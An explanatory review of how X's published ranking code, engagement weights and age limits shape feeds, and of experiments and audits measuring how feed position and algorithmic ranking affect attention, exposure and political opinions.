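Several causes can produce the same decline in retweets. For example, a tweet might get ten retweets a minute at the top of everyone's feed and 0.7 a minute half an hour later, when 30 newer tweets are above it. As with the older stories on Digg, readers may have lost interest, or they may be just as interested but only 7% of them scroll down that far.

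A model based on either explanation could fit the retweet counts perfectly, and both would get the same nDCG. But moving the tweet back to the top would bring only 0.7 retweets a minute if interest had faded, compared with ten if the tweet had only been hard to find.

To separate these explanations, researchers need data for which the explanations predict different results. If interest in a tweet fades at the same rate for everybody, people who follow ten accounts and people who follow 250 should respond to it on roughly the same schedule. If the tweet's place in the feed matters, people who follow more accounts should respond sooner or not at all, because new tweets push older ones down their feeds faster.

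In *How Visibility and Divided Attention Constrain Social Contagion*, Hodas and Lerman (2012) found that Twitter users in 2010 who followed more accounts were less likely to retweet a link, but did so sooner when they retweeted it. According to the formula they fitted, somebody who follows ten accounts has about a 3.4% chance of retweeting a link after seeing it in one tweet, compared with 0.6% for somebody who follows 100. People who follow many accounts may also check Twitter more often, which would make their responses faster, but Hodas and Lerman argued that the difference in activity was too small to explain the result.

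Hodas and Lerman also cite a real case from 2008, when Google News mistakenly featured a 2002 article about United Airlines filing for bankruptcy protection and the company's share price plummeted. They took this as a sign that old information can spread like new information if it is visible enough. But investors presumably reacted because they thought the bankruptcy was new, so the case is weak evidence of how people respond to news they know is old.

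A comparison between people who follow different numbers of accounts could also reflect other differences between them. Random assignment would remove that problem. If Twitter had randomly assigned some users to see the five news accounts' tweets in the new order and others to see them newest first, Servia-Rodríguez and colleagues could have compared how the same tweet did, at the same age, in two different positions. Ten more years of retweet counts from the newest-first feed would have made their weights more precise but would not have allowed that comparison.

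## Do deployed feeds rank by novelty and popularity?

X's For You feed ranks posts for each user by predicting how that user will react to them, whereas Wu and Huberman's rules rank a single list for everyone by votes and age. Age still matters on X, partly because the software discards posts past a certain age. X has not published enough to show how much its predictions depend on the likes a post already has.

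By 2019, Twitter was using a machine-learning model to score every candidate tweet by its predicted relevance to the user (TensorFlow, 2019).

### Two releases of X's code

Outsiders know how X's feed works mainly from two code repositories. Twitter released the first, the-algorithm, in March 2023, and X updated it in July 2023 and September 2025. X published the second, a rewrite called x-algorithm, in January 2026 and expanded it in May and August.

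Bekavac and Mayer (2026), of the University of St. Gallen, audited the September 2025 version of the older code. Because it has about 615,000 lines, they worked backwards from the software that assembles the finished feed. They traced each decision to the data and models behind it, until the trace either ended in the published code or led outside it.

The auditors also excluded code that the 2025 feed no longer uses. Three leftover pipelines from 2023 depend on 36 settings that the 2025 release doesn't define. Without this check, the auditors would have reported those settings as missing parts of the current system.

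The Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* noted that the January 2026 version of the newer code did not appear to include the weights X gives to different reactions. X added them on 13 August. This release made the published code 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report reproduced in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, told TechCrunch that people outside the company could run some of the systems, including the ranker.

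Outsiders can't confirm that X runs the code it published in either release, and in the 2025 version X can override many of the published settings while the system is running.

### From candidates to a finished feed

In the 2025 code, X builds a For You feed in six steps:

1. **Gathering candidates.** The software collects about 1,700 posts. According to X's summary of the repository, about half come from accounts the user follows. The rest come from sources that look for posts matching the user's interests and past interactions.
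2. **Filtering.** It removes duplicates, posts the user has already seen and posts more than 48 hours old.
3. **Predicting engagement.** A model called Navi estimates the probability that the user will take each of 15 actions, such as liking or replying.
4. **Adding up.** The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results.
5. **Adjusting.** It multiplies the total by further factors. By default, a post from an account the user doesn't follow keeps 75% of its score, and so does a reply. A reply from an unfollowed account therefore keeps 56%.
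6. **Mixing.** It combines the top posts with advertisements, suggested accounts and other items.

The 2026 rewrite keeps this general sequence but replaces most of the parts. According to X (2026), a component called Thunder supplies recent posts from followed accounts, and another called Phoenix searches the rest of the platform. Phoenix represents the user and each post as a list of numbers and retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's.

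A second part of Phoenix then predicts how the user will react to each post. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, and it uses the user's past likes, replies and other actions. It scores each post independently of the other candidates. Huberman and Wu's bandit method also treated items as independent, but X's software then partly accounts for competition between posts by reducing the number of similar ones near the top.

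*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the August code, explains that the software gathers a few thousand posts, keeps 50 after scoring and shows 35. The other 15 replace any that fail a later safety check. The software also stores up to 750 scored posts for three minutes and can reuse them if the user refreshes the feed. A post that suddenly becomes popular in that time may therefore not move up until the stored scores expire.

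### Age as a cutoff

The 48-hour limit is the clearest use of novelty in the 2025 code. X wrote the number directly into the code, so Bekavac and Mayer could read the whole rule.

X's filter removes posts once they are 48 hours old but treats all newer posts alike, whereas Wu and Huberman's novelty factor falls steeply from the first few minutes. The filter therefore can't explain why most tweets get so many of their impressions in the first hour or two.

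Other parts of the system may favour newer posts more strongly. The service that finds posts from unfollowed accounts has an age limit of 24 hours by default, but X can set it anywhere from one hour to 30 days. Navi may also predict fewer reactions to older posts, but X has not published the model.

The filter for posts the user has already seen could have a similar effect. Someone who checks the feed every hour has probably seen many of the best posts from earlier in the day, so removing them leaves more room for new ones. But the filter ignores a post's age, so a ten-hour-old post can still appear if the user missed it.

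The 2025 code also has channels for "evergreen" posts, which X selects for extra distribution using criteria it has not published. These channels are off by default, and an evergreen post must still meet the 48-hour limit to enter the main ranking. The limit may not apply to the feed's video carousel, whose code X did not release.

X's 2025 code used the 48-hour rule, but the August 2026 code has several age limits, which depend on where a post comes from.

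### A forecast for one user

The predicted chance that a user will like a post varies between users, even though they all see the same like count. Suppose a post about a football transfer has 10,000 likes. A fan of the club might have an 8% chance of liking it, and someone who never reads about sport a 0.2% chance. If likes have a weight of 0.5, the prediction adds 0.04 to the post's score in the fan's feed and 0.001 in the other person's.

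Forecasts can also rank posts that nobody has reacted to yet. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) used a collection of 40.3 million posts about the 2024 US election. The median post had 17 impressions and no likes, replies or reposts. Sorting these posts by likes would leave at least half of them tied at zero. A forecast can still separate them, because one might come from a close friend and another from an account the user always ignores.

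A count also reflects both a post's appeal and its past exposure. A post with 400 likes from 100,000 views has a like rate of 0.4%, while one with 50 likes from 500 views has a rate of 10%. Sorting by likes ranks the first post higher, although the next viewer is probably more likely to enjoy the second.

Predicted engagement still resembles Wu and Huberman's greedy rule in that both are forecasts of how people will react. The greedy rule forecast the whole audience's votes, while X's model forecasts one user's reactions to one post. Without data about its users, X would also have to forecast the reactions of the whole audience, and a post's age and past reactions would be obvious inputs.

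### Working out a score

The 2023 formula gave a like a weight of 0.5, a repost 1.0 and a reply 13.5. Consider two posts that the model expects to get different kinds of reactions from the same user:

| | Post A | Post B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a like | 10% | 3% |
| Chance of a repost | 2% | 0.5% |
| Chance of a reply | 0.2% | 1% |
| Score with a reply weight of 13.5 | 0.097 | 0.155 |
| Score with a reply weight of 5.0 | 0.080 | 0.070 |

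With the 2023 weights, the scores are:

A = 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 1.0 + 0.002 × 13.5 = 0.097

B = 0.03 × 0.5 + 0.005 × 1.0 + 0.01 × 13.5 = 0.155

B ranks first because the user is more likely to reply to it. If the reply weight falls to 5.0 and the other weights don't change, A ranks first. The two posts tie at a reply weight of 6.25. The order changes even though the posts' ages, like counts and the user's expected behaviour stay the same.

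Li and Gao report that X cut the weight its feed ranking gives to replies from 13.5 to 5.0 in the weights published in August 2026. The weights for likes and reposts were unchanged from 2023. Li and Gao argue that adding up weighted reactions favours misinformation.

A full score has many more terms, because the August model makes about sixty predictions for each post. The table lists the main weights from that release, and its last column gives the prediction that would change the score by 0.05, the same amount as a 10% chance of a like.

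| Predicted action | Weight | Prediction that changes the score by 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copying the post's link | 20 | 0.25% |
| Replying, quoting or sharing by direct message | 5 each | 1% |
| Following the author | 4 | 1.25% |
| Sharing through the phone's share menu | 2 | 2.5% |
| Reposting | 1 | 5% |
| Liking | 0.5 | 10% |
| Clicking on the post | 0.4 | 12.5% |
| Opening a link | 0.2 | 25% |
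| Time spent on the post | 0.004 a second | 12.5 seconds |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 | 0.16% |
| Choosing "not interested" | −43.2 | 0.12% |
| Muting the author | −58.8 | 0.09% |
| Reporting the post | −234 | 0.02% |

The formula multiplies each action's weight by the action's probability, so it doesn't subtract 234 points when somebody reports a post. The widespread claim that one report cancels out 468 likes is wrong because it divides the weights, 234 by 0.5, as if they applied to recorded actions. Reports are rare, so a small weight would make almost no difference to the score. This also explains how muting can have a larger negative weight than blocking without X necessarily considering it worse.

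The weight on time spent gives people who read without reacting some influence over ranking. If the model outputs plain seconds, ten seconds of expected reading adds 0.04 to the score, as much as an 8% chance of a like. The commuter who reads the railway's service notices without reacting to them could therefore still see them ranked highly. In the example, B would overtake A again if the user were likely to spend three seconds longer on it.

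The August code also adds 15 to the reply weight for original posts when the user and the poster follow each other. If this applied to both posts, A would score 0.11 and B 0.22.

The software then adjusts the summed scores. Posts from unfollowed accounts keep 75% of their score, as do replies and reposts from followed accounts. If the user followed only B's author, A would fall from 0.08 to 0.06 and rank behind B. The software also reduces the scores of an author's later posts in the same feed. The first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third about 44%, and later ones at least 25%.

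X's ranking weights are still changing. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread on the December 2026 code, Mick reports that the like weight had risen to 0.708 and the penalty for "not interested" had grown in steps from 43.2 to 55.72. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* noted after the 2023 release that platforms often adjust such weights. An experiment on X therefore tests the ranking formula in use at the time. Gauthier and colleagues, for example, recruited their participants in 2023, three years before X published the lower reply weight.

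### Where popularity can still enter

Popularity can affect the feed before posts are scored. One of the older system's sources searches a network that links users to the posts they have interacted with. If many people close to the user in this network have liked a post, the search has more paths by which it could find it. This kind of popularity is partly personal, because likes from people far from the user in the network may not help the search find the post.

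The 2025 code also uses a simple like count in one place. It looks up a score for how well a post matches the user's interests only if the post has at least nine likes. Navi therefore receives an extra piece of information about a post once it has nine likes, but X has not published the model needed to determine how much this helps.

An author's popularity can also affect ranking. The older code calculates a reputation score from the network of followers, using a version of PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. An account scores higher if other high-scoring accounts follow it. In the 2025 feed this score is only an input to the ranking model, so its effect is unknown.

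The newer code retrieves posts' engagement counts, but X doesn't explain in its description what they are for. X says it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature" and lets the transformer learn relevance from users' engagement histories. The model could still learn that people tend to like a certain author's posts, and the author's popularity would then affect the score even if the model didn't use a like count.

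Li and Gao's simulation suggests that a ranker can distribute exposure very unequally without using posts' reaction counts as inputs. They built a small version of the 2023 ranker that learned to predict reaction counts from 18 features of the account, the tweet and the time of posting. In a test on 18,884 tweets, the top 10% received 82.5% of the simulated exposure, compared with 98.1% of impressions on the real platform. Popularity reinforcement could explain some of the difference, but so could anything else the simulation left out.

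Some rules help less popular posts. The August code can move one post up to around 15th or 16th place if the post has fewer than 1,000 impressions and its author has fewer than 1,000 followers. By December, according to Mick, X had raised the follower limit to 50,000. Sorting by popularity would instead move less popular posts down, as it did in Wu and Huberman's simulation.

X has also written a bandit version of this rule. A post with 20 views and one like has an observed like rate of 5%, but the true rate could easily be 1% or 15%. The software would draw a plausible rate at random for each eligible post and promote the post with the highest draw. A post with few views would sometimes be chosen because its rate is so uncertain, and showing it would give a better estimate of that rate. Unlike Huberman and Wu's method, this would choose only one post in the feed. X had it switched off by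 default in August.

X had written another rule but not switched it on by December. It would cut the score of a post from an unfollowed account by 70% if the post had more than seven reposts per 100 likes, or an unusually large number of link clicks. Mick reports that X calls this pattern "negativity".

A model that is good at predicting what people will like will tend to choose posts that many other people have liked. A feed full of heavily liked posts therefore would not by itself show that the software uses like counts to rank them.

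### The 13 missing components

Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where the 2025 feed depends on something outside the published code. The table compares these gaps with the 2026 rewrite. "Not explained" means that X's description of the newer repository does not cover the point.

| Missing from the 2025 code | Position in the 2026 rewrite |
| --- | --- |
| The Navi ranking model | Phoenix does this job |
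| The Phoenix ranking model, then an optional alternative | Partly supplied |
| Scores for how well posts match a user's interests | Phoenix's search does a similar job |
| Settings and data for authors' reputation scores | X's description mentions no such scores |
| The model and prompts that produce Grok's labels for posts | Partly supplied |
| Definitions of those labels, including political leaning | Not explained |
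| The key to Grok's topic categories | Not explained |
| The source of the list of evergreen posts | Not explained |
| The process that fills the index of evergreen videos | Not explained |
| The source of gold, gray and older checkmarks | Not explained |
| The software behind the video carousel | Not explained |
| The live values of 30 ranking weights | Supplied, but for the new system |
| The on/off switches for Grok's labels, Phoenix, evergreen channels and logging | Partly supplied |

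The August release clearly supplies only the missing weights. The 2025 code set all 30 weights to zero by default and took the real values from elsewhere. The new weights apply to predictions from a different ranker, Phoenix, so researchers can't use them to reconstruct the feed that Navi ranked.

X has published Phoenix's design and a small trained version, which produces real predictions but does not rank the live feed. It has also published software that labels posts for spam and rule violations. *What's missing*, an unsigned inventory of the August code, lists the prompts for that software and the trained parameters of the live Phoenix model among the things X withheld.

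The trained model is the missing piece that matters most for judging the role of age and popularity. With it, a researcher could change only a post's age or like count and see whether the model predicted different reactions from the same user. Researchers can't learn this from the weights, because the software applies them only after the model has made its predictions.

### How well does the simple formula fit?

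Other large platforms also rely on learned models. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* (2026) describes several machine-learning models that together select and order suggested posts. Meta says the models and their inputs change frequently. Its *Instagram Feed AI system* (2026) describes one system for posts from accounts a user follows and another for suggestions. These general descriptions don't show that either service multiplies novelty by popularity.

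"Novelty times popularity" leaves out the most important part of X's formula, the software's data about the individual user. It also leaves out X's commercial decisions. The code X first released in 2023 multiplied the scores of posts by authors with a blue checkmark, which X sells by subscription, by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. In a follower's feed, a paying author's post with a predicted-engagement score of 0.03 could therefore outrank a non-paying author's post with a score of 0.10. X later removed that multiplier, but the checkmark was still an input to the ranking model in 2025.

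The greedy rule may do better at predicting which posts are near the top across millions of feeds. Averaging over many users cancels out much of the difference in their tastes, and the posts that remain near the top will tend to be recent and widely liked. The rule could then match the average order fairly well even if X's model used neither a post's age nor its like count. But it would poorly predict what happens when X changes a weight. In the example, cutting the reply weight swapped the two posts, but their ages and like counts stayed the same, so their scores under the greedy rule did too.

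## Does a post's place in the feed change the attention it gets?

X's published code shows how the software orders posts, but not how much attention a post gains by moving up. Watching a live feed can't show this either, because the top posts may get more attention for being more appealing. Wu and Huberman's position factors for Digg have a similar weakness, since the top story there was always the newest. Researchers therefore need to show the same item in different positions, or give similar people feeds ranked by different rules.

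### Eight versions of the same music chart

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website called Music Lab. There, 14,341 people, mostly teenagers and young adults in the United States, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. A fifth of the participants, the independent group, saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song.

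All eight worlds started with the same songs and no downloads. If a song's success depended only on its appeal, the song would do about equally well in each world.

In the researchers' first experiment, each participant saw the songs in a grid in random order, so a high download count didn't give a song a better place. In the second, participants in the eight worlds saw the songs in a single column with the most downloaded one at the top.

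In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group. Success was also harder to predict in the worlds. Salganik and colleagues measured unpredictability as the average gap between two worlds in a song's share of downloads, so a song with 4% of the downloads in one world and 1% in another has a gap of three percentage points. Chance alone would produce some gaps, so they also compared random halves of the independent group, and found that the gaps between worlds were larger. The independent group's most downloaded songs rarely did badly in the worlds, and its least downloaded songs rarely did very well, but almost any other result was possible.

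Inequality and unpredictability were both higher in the second experiment, which suggests that sorting by popularity strengthens popularity reinforcement. But the sorted list may have worked partly by making the counts easier to notice, and no group saw the songs sorted by popularity without the counts to test this. The participants also differed, with 36% female in the first experiment and 74% in the second. That difference probably matters less, because Salganik and Watts got similar results when they repeated the sorted version with 2,930 new participants, 38% of them female (*Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, 2009).

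Popularity seems to have changed which songs people tried, but not whether they liked them. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, reanalysed the data, treating listening to a song and downloading it as separate decisions, and found that other people's choices affected only listening. The totals from the second experiment fit this finding, as 40% of listens in the eight worlds ended in a download, compared with 39% in the independent group.

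The popularity doesn't have to be real to have an effect. In *Leading the Herd astray*, an experiment with 12,207 participants, the researchers inverted the songs' true popularity. Most songs then gained or lost downloads in line with their false popularity, but the market as a whole did not settle into the inverted order.

### The same Reddit posts in ten positions

Participants who saw Music Lab's songs sorted by popularity always saw the download counts too. *The Ranking Effect* (Chan, Saha and colleagues, 2025) varied position and visible counts separately. It showed 585 American Reddit users screenshots of r/popular, the feed Reddit shows to visitors who haven't logged in. Each screenshot contained ten posts, and participants had two minutes to choose one to three they wanted to read more about. Everyone did this for three sets of posts.

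For each set, the researchers made ten versions by rotating the posts. In each new version, the top post moved to the bottom and the others moved up one place, until every post had appeared in every position. Rotating instead of shuffling kept nearly all the posts next to the same neighbours. Some participants saw the numbers of upvotes and comments, while others saw the same posts without them.

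A post in positions 6 to 10 had about 40% lower odds of being chosen than the same post at the top. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the chance of being chosen fell by a little less than 40%. Participants chose the top post on about 36% of screens and each post in the bottom half on about 23%, on average.

The decline was uneven. With the counts hidden, the fourth position did almost as well as the first, and the tenth did slightly better than the ninth. Assuming a steady rate of decline, the odds fall by about 6.6% per place.

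Only 27 participants (4.6%) said that a post's position had influenced their choices, while 94% mentioned its content. But moving a post from the bottom half to the top raised its odds of selection by about two-thirds, a larger effect than that of a general interest in its topic, which raised them by about 40%. Regular visits to the community the post came from raised the odds by about 110%.

Participants also rated some of the posts for relevance, quality and whether they seemed misleading. A post's position had no significant effect on any of these ratings. This resembles the Music Lab result, where popularity brought a song more listeners but did not make them more likely to download it. However, the rating form opened in a pop-up window that covered the rest of the feed, so participants may have judged each post without thinking about its position.

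### When vote counts matter

Showing the vote and comment counts had no significant effect on selection either. The estimate was a 14% rise in the odds, but the 95% interval runs from a 23% fall to a 63% rise, so it doesn't rule out a large effect.

The estimate for the number of upvotes is more precise. Each extra 1,000 upvotes changed the odds by between −0.6% and +1.2%. An extra 10,000 would therefore change them by at most about 13%, much less than the effect of moving from the bottom half to the top.

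Most of the posts already had tens of thousands of upvotes, which may have made the counts useless for telling the posts apart. On Music Lab, the counts started at zero. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes another experiment, by Muchnik and colleagues, in which small numbers did matter. They gave randomly chosen comments on a site similar to Reddit an upvote or a downvote as soon as the comments appeared. The experiment covered more than 100,000 comments, including a control group.

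Comments that started with an upvote were more likely to get further upvotes. Those that started with a downvote got more downvotes, but also more upvotes, apparently because other users were correcting the initial downvote. Their overall score didn't differ significantly from the control group's.

### What screenshots leave out

Chan and colleagues used screenshots, so each post stayed where the researchers put it. On a live feed, a post that gets more clicks at the top may then stay there longer. The experiment measures the effect of position without this reinforcement from popularity.

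Each feed also stopped after ten posts. In earlier observations of r/popular, which Chan and colleagues cite, engagement fell more sharply much further down. The difference between first place and fiftieth could therefore be far larger than 40%, and it might affect people's judgements as well as their choices.

Participants had to choose at least one post, so the results show how people divide their attention among posts but not whether a better order would make them read more in total. They also couldn't play videos or open posts, so choosing a post showed only that they wanted to read it, not that they would have read past the first sentence. However, 81% said they were likely to see similar content in their usual feeds.

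### Popularity without better posts

In *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure*, Morini, Pansanella and colleagues (2026) simulated the feedback that a screenshot can't show. Their main simulation ran for 30 days with 1,000 simulated users. Each time a user was due to react or comment, the software offered 12 posts from the previous 36 hours, and the user picked one at random. Users also published posts at random, and their comments counted as posts.

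No post was more appealing than any other, and users didn't prefer the top of the list, so ranking could help a post only by placing it among the 12. If early success led to later success, it couldn't be because users had recognised a better post.

The table compares five rules. A higher Gini coefficient means the software distributed exposure less equally. The last column gives the highest correlation between a post's early popularity and its later exposure.

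| Ranking rule | Posts shown at least once | Gini, posts | Gini, authors | Early popularity and later exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newest first, all posts | 38.5% | 0.68 | 0.32 | not measured |
| Most popular first, all posts | 1.8% | 0.99 | 0.85 | close to 1 |
| Collaborative filtering | 99.4% | 0.20 | 0.26 | below 0.03 |
| Newest first, with followed accounts favoured | 93.1% | 0.57 | 0.37 | below 0.15 |
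| Most popular first, with followed accounts favoured | 74.3% | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

The most-popular-first rule gave a post two points for each reaction and one for each comment. A post with a single reaction or comment outranked every post that had neither, so it appeared in more feeds and could collect more points. Once 12 recent posts had points, a new post with none couldn't get into a feed until some of the others passed the 36-hour limit. Much the same happened on Wu and Huberman's simulated Digg page, which had no age limit to remove old posts.

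A post's points at two hours old predicted its later exposure almost perfectly. Because the reactions were random, some posts got ahead by luck, and the ranking rule then gave them more exposure. A strong link between early and later popularity on a real platform therefore isn't evidence that the early voters had good judgement.

Reserving up to 60% of each feed for posts by accounts the user followed weakened this effect, because different users chose from different posts and many more posts had a chance of being seen. But when these feeds ranked posts by popularity, the 5% of authors with the most connections reached a share of users up to about 40 percentage points larger than when the feeds showed the newest posts first. Ranking all posts by popularity, without favouring followed accounts, gave these authors no such advantage.

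The protection also shrank as the network grew. In simulations with up to 10,000 users, ranking posts by popularity among followed accounts had effects increasingly like ranking them by popularity among everyone. The researchers kept the network's density roughly constant, so users in the largest simulation had about ten times as many connections. A platform could have millions of users without each of them following thousands of accounts, so the loss of protection may depend more on how many accounts people follow than on the platform's size.

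Collaborative filtering recommends what similar users have liked. The simulated version ranked posts by how many likes they had from the 50 users whose likes overlapped most with a person's own. It spread exposure very evenly, but mainly because users liked posts at random, so each person had a different set of 50. On real platforms many people like the same things, and Morini and colleagues cite earlier research in which collaborative filtering made popular items more dominant.

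### Whole feeds on Twitter and X

Outside researchers can't switch off a deployed feed's many signals one at a time, but they can compare the whole ranked feed with another feed. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* used the randomly chosen users whom Twitter had kept on the newest-first feed since 2016. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) studied the feeds of American users in February 2023, a few months before Twitter became X. In *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024) ran 120 dummy accounts on X around the 2024 presidential election.

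| Study | Baseline | Measure | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* | Other users, randomly assigned to the newest-first feed | Extra users reached by a party's tweets | Canada: Conservatives 167%, Liberals 43% |
| Efstratiou and colleagues | The same users' chronological feeds | Number of users, out of 376, with an account in their feed | Elon Musk's account: 94 in the chronological feed, 179 in the ranked one |
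| Ye and colleagues | For amplification, dummy accounts following a politically balanced mix | Appearances by unfollowed accounts, weighted by position | Average Gini coefficient above 0.45 |

### Twitter's own randomized comparison

Huszár and colleagues compared nearly two million daily users of the newest-first feed with a sample of users of the ranked feed. They counted a tweet as seen if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. This measures exposure rather than attention, since half a second is hardly long enough to read a tweet.

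A study of tweets by legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020 found that every party reached more people through the ranked feed than through the newest-first feed. Amplification of 167% would mean that a party whose tweets reached 100 of every 1,000 users on the newest-first feed reached 267 of every 1,000 on the ranked one. In every country except Germany, the main right-wing party gained significantly more than the main left-wing party.

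For individual politicians, party and amplification were not significantly linked. The two results are compatible because politicians in the same party can share an audience. Suppose two politicians each reach the same 100 people on the newest-first feed, and ranking doubles each one's audience to 200. If they still reach the same people, the party's combined reach doubles to 200. If the two audiences of 200 don't overlap, it quadruples to 400. A party can therefore gain more than its rival even if ranking amplifies their individual members equally.

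The parties may have tweeted in different ways, so the gap between them also doesn't show that the software favoured conservative views. Twitter said that what people see depends on how they use the service as well as how the company designed it.

Because Twitter assigned the feeds at random, the comparison is strong evidence that ranking changed exposure. Huszár and colleagues think the true effect was probably larger, since people on the newest-first feed still saw retweets by people whose feeds Twitter had ranked. But the ranked feed both chose and reordered tweets, so the comparison can't show how much of a party's gain came from a higher place on the screen.

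### The same users, two feeds

Efstratiou and colleagues used data from Milli and colleagues, who had captured each participant's ranked and chronological feeds at the same time. Comparing feeds from the same person avoids the usual problem that people with different feeds may also have different tastes. To balance the sample politically, Efstratiou and colleagues matched 188 right-leaning users with 188 similar left-leaning ones.

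About 22,900 accounts appeared in these users' chronological feeds, but only about 11,800 appeared in their ranked feeds. Exposure was also more centralized in the ranked feeds. They scored 0.46, compared with 0.24 for the chronological feeds, on a scale where 1 means one account dominates completely.

Musk's account explains much of that rise. It was the most widely seen account in both feeds, but ranking increased its reach from a quarter of the users to almost half. The next nine accounts were mostly different in the two feeds, but their combined reach hardly changed. The number of users reached by each account adds up to 421 for the chronological feed and 431 for the ranked feed. News organisations such as the Associated Press and the *New York Times* became less prominent, while political commentators and entertainment accounts became more so.

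Efstratiou and colleagues then ran a regression on 2,667 accounts that at least three participants followed, to find which features were associated with gaining or losing reach. Accounts that posted more agitating tweets tended to gain reach, as did those that Musk had replied to or retweeted. An account's number of followers had no significant association with the change. Popularity may still have mattered, because accounts with many followers already reached many people through the chronological feed, and follower count doesn't measure the popularity of individual posts.

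Right-leaning accounts gained more reach overall, but leaning right gave no separate advantage in the regression after controlling for posting style, verification and contact with Musk. Left-leaning accounts still lost reach after these controls. These are correlations, and contact with Musk is especially hard to interpret because his replies may have brought accounts more exposure, or he may have replied to accounts because the ranked feed was already promoting them.

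Ranking may also reduce exposure for posts with links to other websites. In the regression, accounts that posted more links tended to lose reach in the ranked feed. Galeazzi, Paudel and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing The Secret Power*, found a similar pattern in view counts from two large collections of tweets. After they adjusted for the author's popularity, the median visibility score of tweets with links was about an eighth of the score for other tweets in a collection about the war in Ukraine, and about a quarter in one about the 2024 US election. They had no alternative feed for comparison, so some of the gap could exist because users find posts with links less interesting. The paired feeds are better evidence that ranking played a part.

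### Recommendations during the 2024 election

Posts from accounts a user doesn't follow don't appear in a chronological feed, so Ye and colleagues needed another baseline for them. They set up four groups of 30 dummy accounts. One group followed left-leaning politicians and media, another right-leaning ones, a third a balanced mix, and the fourth nobody. From October to mid-November 2024, they collected 9.79 million tweets from these accounts' For You feeds.

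The Gini coefficient was highest for the right-leaning dummy accounts, which means a smaller set of recommended accounts dominated their feeds. But an average above 0.45 doesn't show how much of the inequality the ranking caused. Some accounts post far more than others, so a chronological list of every post on X would also be unequal. The figure also isn't comparable with those from Morini and colleagues' simulation, because it leaves out accounts that the feed never showed.

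The balanced group is a more useful baseline for measuring the effect of whom a user follows. Compared with that group, the left-leaning dummies saw more from left-leaning accounts and less from right-leaning ones, and the right-leaning dummies saw the reverse. Among the most recommended accounts, those that gained exposure got an average of 37% more in the left-leaning group and 30% more in the right-leaning group.

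These percentages aren't comparable with Twitter's because Ye and colleagues added 1 to both exposure scores before dividing them. This avoids dividing by zero but makes the percentage changes smaller. If an account's score doubles from 1 to 2, for example, the formula gives (2 + 1) / (1 + 1) − 1, or an increase of 50% instead of 100%.

In calculating the scores, Ye and colleagues also assumed that tweets near the top of the feed get more attention. They weighted tweets using a curve on which the first fifth of the feed receives 70% of the attention. They took those proportions from research on TikTok and YouTube, where the most-viewed fifth of an account's videos get more than 70% of its views. That research measured how views vary between videos, not how attention falls as people scroll down a feed.

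In a feed of 500 tweets, the curve gives the tenth tweet about 90% of the weight of the first. In Chan and colleagues' experiment, the tenth post was selected about two-thirds as often as the first. Reddit users choosing from ten posts may behave differently from people scrolling through X, but if attention on X falls as quickly, the audit underweights the accounts that X places at the very top.

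## Does changed attention change beliefs?

In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned several hundred Americans who had been reading X in chronological order to switch to its algorithmic feed for seven weeks. By the end, these users' opinions on policy and current events were slightly more conservative than those of people who had stayed on the chronological feed. Because the assignment was random, the feed is the most likely cause. People who switched in the opposite direction did not become more liberal.

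### Switching ranking on and off

The survey company YouGov recruited the participants from members of its American panel who used X at least several times a month. Because people started on different feeds, the random assignment created two experiments. Of the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, 580 were assigned to the algorithmic feed and 626 to stay on the chronological one. Of the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed, 1,841 were assigned to the chronological feed and 1,918 to stay on the algorithmic one. Gauthier and colleagues compared people only with others who had started on the same feed.

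| | Stayed on chronological | Chronological to algorithmic | Stayed on algorithmic | Algorithmic to chronological |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Republican policy priorities (average score) | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

The first row measures how highly people prioritized issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. The last row is about Volodymyr Zelensky, the president of Ukraine.

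Turning on ranking shifted people's answers 0.12 SD in a conservative direction on an index of all the questions about policy and current news (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21). Engagement rose by 0.14 SD.

Switching ranking off moved the same index by 0.017 SD, also in a conservative direction, and the change was not significant. The published p-value implies an interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06, which rules out a liberal shift close to as large as the conservative shift from switching ranking on. The two estimates add up to 0.14. They would add up to about zero if switching ranking off reversed the effect of switching it on, and chance alone would then produce a sum that large less than 1% of the time.

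Neither switching ranking on nor switching it off significantly changed an index that combined partisanship with affective polarization. For people who switched it on, the interval for the effect runs from roughly −0.04 to 0.03 SD. This rules out a large change in hostility between the parties, but a change of 0.02 SD could easily have gone undetected.

Nearly all of the shift in opinions came from Republicans and Independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved. Gauthier and colleagues warn that their sample was too small to compare such groups reliably.

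### What the algorithmic feed contained

Several hundred participants also ran a browser extension that captured both of their feeds. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. The paper describes this as a 480% increase, but 4.8 times as many likes is a 380% increase.

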